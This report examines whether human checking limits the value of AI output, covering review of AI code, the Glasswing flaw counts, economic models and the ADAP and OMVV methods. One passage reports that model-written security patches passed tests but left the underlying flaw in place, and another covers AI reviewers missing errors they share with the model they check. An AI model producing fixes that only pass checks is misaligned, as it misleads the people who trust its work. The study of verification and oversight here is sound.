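Human review has also become less common in public AI software. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines more than 2,000 open-source projects from AI developers and other large organizations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with such signs. That gap disappears after weighting by contributor, so it may reflect who uses AI rather than how reviewers treat AI code. The review rate for the most automated contributors fell below 30%, but it was already only about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were in use.

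### From written code to released software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, before the tools were as common. With all the tools together, commits (saved sets of code changes) rose by 180%, the number of projects that developers worked on by 50%, and software releases by 30%.

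The 180% and 30% figures cover different tools. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers estimated no effect on releases for agents that work alone, because such agents can't release software. The 30% covers only autocomplete and developer-supervised agents, which together raised commits by 140%, still far more than releases.

Demirer and colleagues explain it by treating software production as a chain of stages, where people at each stage add their own effort to what arrives from the stage before. If the incoming work grows A-fold and human effort stays the same, the stage's output is multiplied by

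[θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

Here θ (theta) measures how strongly the stage's output depends on the incoming work, and σ (sigma) measures how easily extra incoming work can replace human effort. The estimate of σ is 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. If θ were 0.5, 1% more incoming work would produce about 0.5% more output. With 2.8 times as much incoming work, output would rise by 24%, and even an unlimited supply would raise it by only 26%.

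Human effort in this model includes design, coordination and deciding when a product is ready, as well as reviewing, so the estimate of σ can't show how much of the delay comes from checking. Counts of projects and releases are also imperfect measures of progress, because a developer can do twice as much work on the same project and a release can contain more changes than before.

Evidence from four app marketplaces suggests an obstacle other than checking. The number of new apps has risen in most of them since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen in any. Users may not want the extra apps or may not have found them yet, and faster code review would solve neither problem.

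### Hypotheses waiting for tests

In science, checking an idea often means testing it. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), which draws on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, calls validation of AI-generated ideas the biggest question that AI agents raise for policymakers and research funders. The interviews covered a single company and collected opinions, so they don't measure how much research is already waiting for tests.

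If AI makes hypotheses easier to generate while testing continues at the same pace, more of them will have to wait to be tested. But a laboratory that can run ten experiments a year will probably learn more by choosing them from 100 ideas than from 20, if its scientists can tell which ideas are promising.

### Security flaws waiting for people

In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives security researchers access to Anthropic's strongest models to find flaws in important software. Anthropic also searches open-source programs itself and reports the flaws it finds to the programs' *maintainers*, the people who look after the code, many of them volunteers. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals, which stood as follows on 2 November.

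| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without such a review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

At the top of the table, checking is clearly the bottleneck. The outside firms have reviewed only 17% of the possible flaws, and Anthropic calls human review the "rate limiting step". Further down, the cause of the delay is harder to identify, because maintainers have to confirm each flaw themselves but also write a fix, make sure it breaks nothing else and release it. They have responded to at least 3,000 reports of flaws that they haven't patched.

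Fixing these flaws is hard for AI too. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two leading models of mid-2026 to patch six serious flaws. The models rarely closed every known route of attack without changing how the program behaved. Some patches passed the tests but left the underlying cause in place, so a person would still have to check a model's patches.

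The security firm VulnCheck counted 217 fixed flaws, compared with Anthropic's 629. VulnCheck used Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings, which on 2 November also listed 4,866 as reported to maintainers, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. According to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), the counts differ because Anthropic includes every reported flaw for which a fix now exists, while VulnCheck counts ledger entries with the status "fixed". The 4,866 therefore probably include about 400 flaws that maintainers have already patched.

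The trend also depends on how fixes are counted. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 15 new fixes between early September and early November, while Anthropic's model runs added almost 12,000 possible flaws. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, which may explain its harsh tone, as KIberblick points out. But *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) gave Anthropic's own count of patched flaws as 421 in September, so by that measure maintainers patched 208 more in about two months. Even by that count, Claude found possible flaws more than 50 times as fast as maintainers patched them.

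Anthropic has started to pass some of the checking on to maintainers. In October it began offering them a scanning service, and it has sent nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports to projects that asked for every report, according to Poireault. By early November, Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, had assessed 25 of the reports he received. He found that 19 described no vulnerability and six described minor ones, so he checked about four reports for each real flaw.

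By contrast, the outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the firms' rate includes duplicates and bugs that a maintainer may decide not to fix (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026), and curl is only one project, whose code many people had already examined. But the curl example shows that a model can easily write a report that takes a volunteer a lot of work to assess.

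### The argument that human checking will become scarce

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that the whole economy is heading for this problem. In their account, the cost of automating a task falls exponentially as computing power and knowledge accumulate, but the cost of verifying the result can't fall nearly as fast because it depends on people's time and experience. Human capacity to verify then becomes the scarce input, and companies profit more from guaranteeing what AI systems produce than from running them.

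The argument assumes that a result is worth little until someone has verified it, that people must do the verifying, and that their capacity to do it grows slowly. Catalini thinks this capacity could shrink. He told Murray in an interview in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs* that people learn to judge work by first doing it in junior jobs, which AI is starting to take over. The paper cites research showing that employment fell by around 16% among younger workers in jobs exposed to AI.

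Catalini and colleagues call using AI models to check AI output a tempting shortcut, because models with the same assumptions can make the same errors. Suppose a model makes a mistake in 10% of its work and an AI reviewer normally catches nine out of ten mistakes. If the reviewer is equally likely to miss every kind of mistake, 1% of the work contains an uncaught error. But if half of the mistakes come from a misunderstanding that both models share, the reviewer misses all of those and a tenth of the others, so 5.5% of the work contains an uncaught error. The reviewer's approval would look the same in both cases.

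Programmers already use AI heavily in code review but still do part of the work themselves. In a survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), only 1% of developers had no experience with AI review. Most used AI to understand a change, and between 13% and 23% let it write review comments on its own. But 89% said they checked whether the AI's comments were valid, so using AI saves reviewers some work but also adds checking.

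Some kinds of work can be verified without people. A computer can check the steps of a formal proof, for example, although mathematicians still have to read the OpenAI manuscripts that came without one. Where no such check exists, whether AI can replace human reviewers depends on how accurate AI reviewers are. The company that He and colleagues studied relied on AI to review most of its code, but nobody measured how many faults it missed. Anthropic has good reason to trust its own models but still pays outside firms to confirm security flaws.

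The company's experience also shows that output can keep growing when human checking runs short, if managers are willing to check less. Catalini and colleagues expect competition to push companies to do this and warn that output would then grow faster than its real value. A shortage of checking may therefore lead to more undetected faults rather than unused AI, and counts of pull requests or releases would not reflect the shortage.

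### Ranking answers before checking them

Users can make a limited supply of expensive checks go further. If they need only one good answer, they can have a model produce many candidates, rank them with a cheap score and check the most promising first. Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci (2026), in *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify*, write the cost of such a search as

total cost = (cost of generating and scoring a candidate × number of candidates) + (cost of a check × number of checks)

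Suppose generating a candidate answer costs $1 and checking it costs $10. One candidate in ten gets a high score, and half of these are correct, compared with only 2% of the rest. If every candidate is checked, each costs $11 in total and 6.8% are correct, so a correct answer costs about $162 on average. If only the high scorers are checked, the average cost per candidate falls to $2 and 5% of all candidates are confirmed correct, so a correct answer costs $40 on average.

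If users knew these probabilities, the best policy would be to check a candidate only when its chance of being correct exceeds a threshold τ (tau), which satisfies

cost of a check × average of max(chance of being correct − τ, 0) = τ × cost of a candidate

In the example, τ is 25%. The lowest possible average cost is the cost of a check divided by τ, which again gives $40.

In practice, users don't know the probabilities, which vary from question to question. ADAP, the method in Dughmi and colleagues' paper, therefore starts with a small budget. It generates a few candidates, checks those with the highest scores and stops at the first correct one. If none is correct, it roughly doubles the budget, adds new candidates to the unchecked ones and tries again, so harder questions get a larger search.

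The tests of ADAP used problems from the HMMT mathematics competition and programming tasks from LiveCodeBench, limited to those for which the model had produced at least one correct answer. They compared ADAP with fixed policies, which use the same number of candidates and checks on every problem. ADAP always found a correct answer, at an average cost 2.9 times lower in mathematics and 5.5 times lower in programming than the lowest-cost fixed policy that also always succeeded. With ADAP's average budget, the best fixed policy succeeded in 74.4% of mathematics trials and 88% of programming trials.

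The method requires higher-scoring candidates to be at least as likely to be correct as lower-scoring ones. Even then, a score that barely separates candidates saves little checking. For example, Garrity compared severity ratings for flaws in Anthropic's ledger that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. A maintainer who started with the flaws Claude rated high or critical would still have to read almost all the reports.

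### Sending only doubtful cases to the expensive check

Ranking doesn't help when every output needs a verdict, as in code review. Hajihashemi and Shen (2026), in *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints*, propose a method for a steady stream of answers, called OMVV. It uses several cheap verifiers and one expensive, fully reliable check, and handles each answer as follows:

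1. It picks one cheap verifier at random, favouring those that have been accurate and inexpensive so far.
2. It combines that verifier's score with the share of the model's other attempts that gave the same answer.
3. It accepts the answer if the combined score is above an upper threshold, rejects it if the score is below a lower threshold, and sends anything in between to the expensive check.
4. It also sends a small random share of the accepted and rejected answers to the expensive check, and uses the results to adjust the thresholds.

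Suppose a cheap verifier costs $0.10 per answer and the expensive check costs $10 per answer. If 200 of 1,000 answers fall between the thresholds and the user spot-checks 5% of the other 800, the expensive check runs 240 times. The total is $2,500, compared with $10,000 for running the expensive check on all 1,000 answers.

Without the spot checks, nothing would correct a cheap verifier that confidently accepted wrong answers. Because spot checks are rare, the method gives their results more weight. At a rate of 5%, each result counts 20 times as much as one from the doubtful range, similar to how Wang weighted occasional true scores in training. If a spot check finds a wrong answer that the verifier accepted, the method raises the upper threshold sharply and sends more answers to the expensive check.

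In tests on mathematics, logic and factual questions, Hajihashemi and Shen report that choosing among several cheap verifiers gave higher accuracy at a lower cost than using any single one, over a range of budgets. The single-verifier methods also sent doubtful cases to the expensive check, so the gain comes from choosing among verifiers and is separate from the saving in the $2,500 example.

Spot checks would also measure what share of the code changes approved by AI reviewers are faulty, which reversal rates leave open. A company whose AI reviewers approve 1,000 changes a month could pick 50 at random for careful human review, at a cost of $10,000 if each takes two hours at $100 an hour. If people found serious faults in five of them, the best estimate of the rate among all approved changes would be 10%. Because the sample is small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 22%,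 so the company would need several months of spot checks to find out whether its AI reviewers were good enough.
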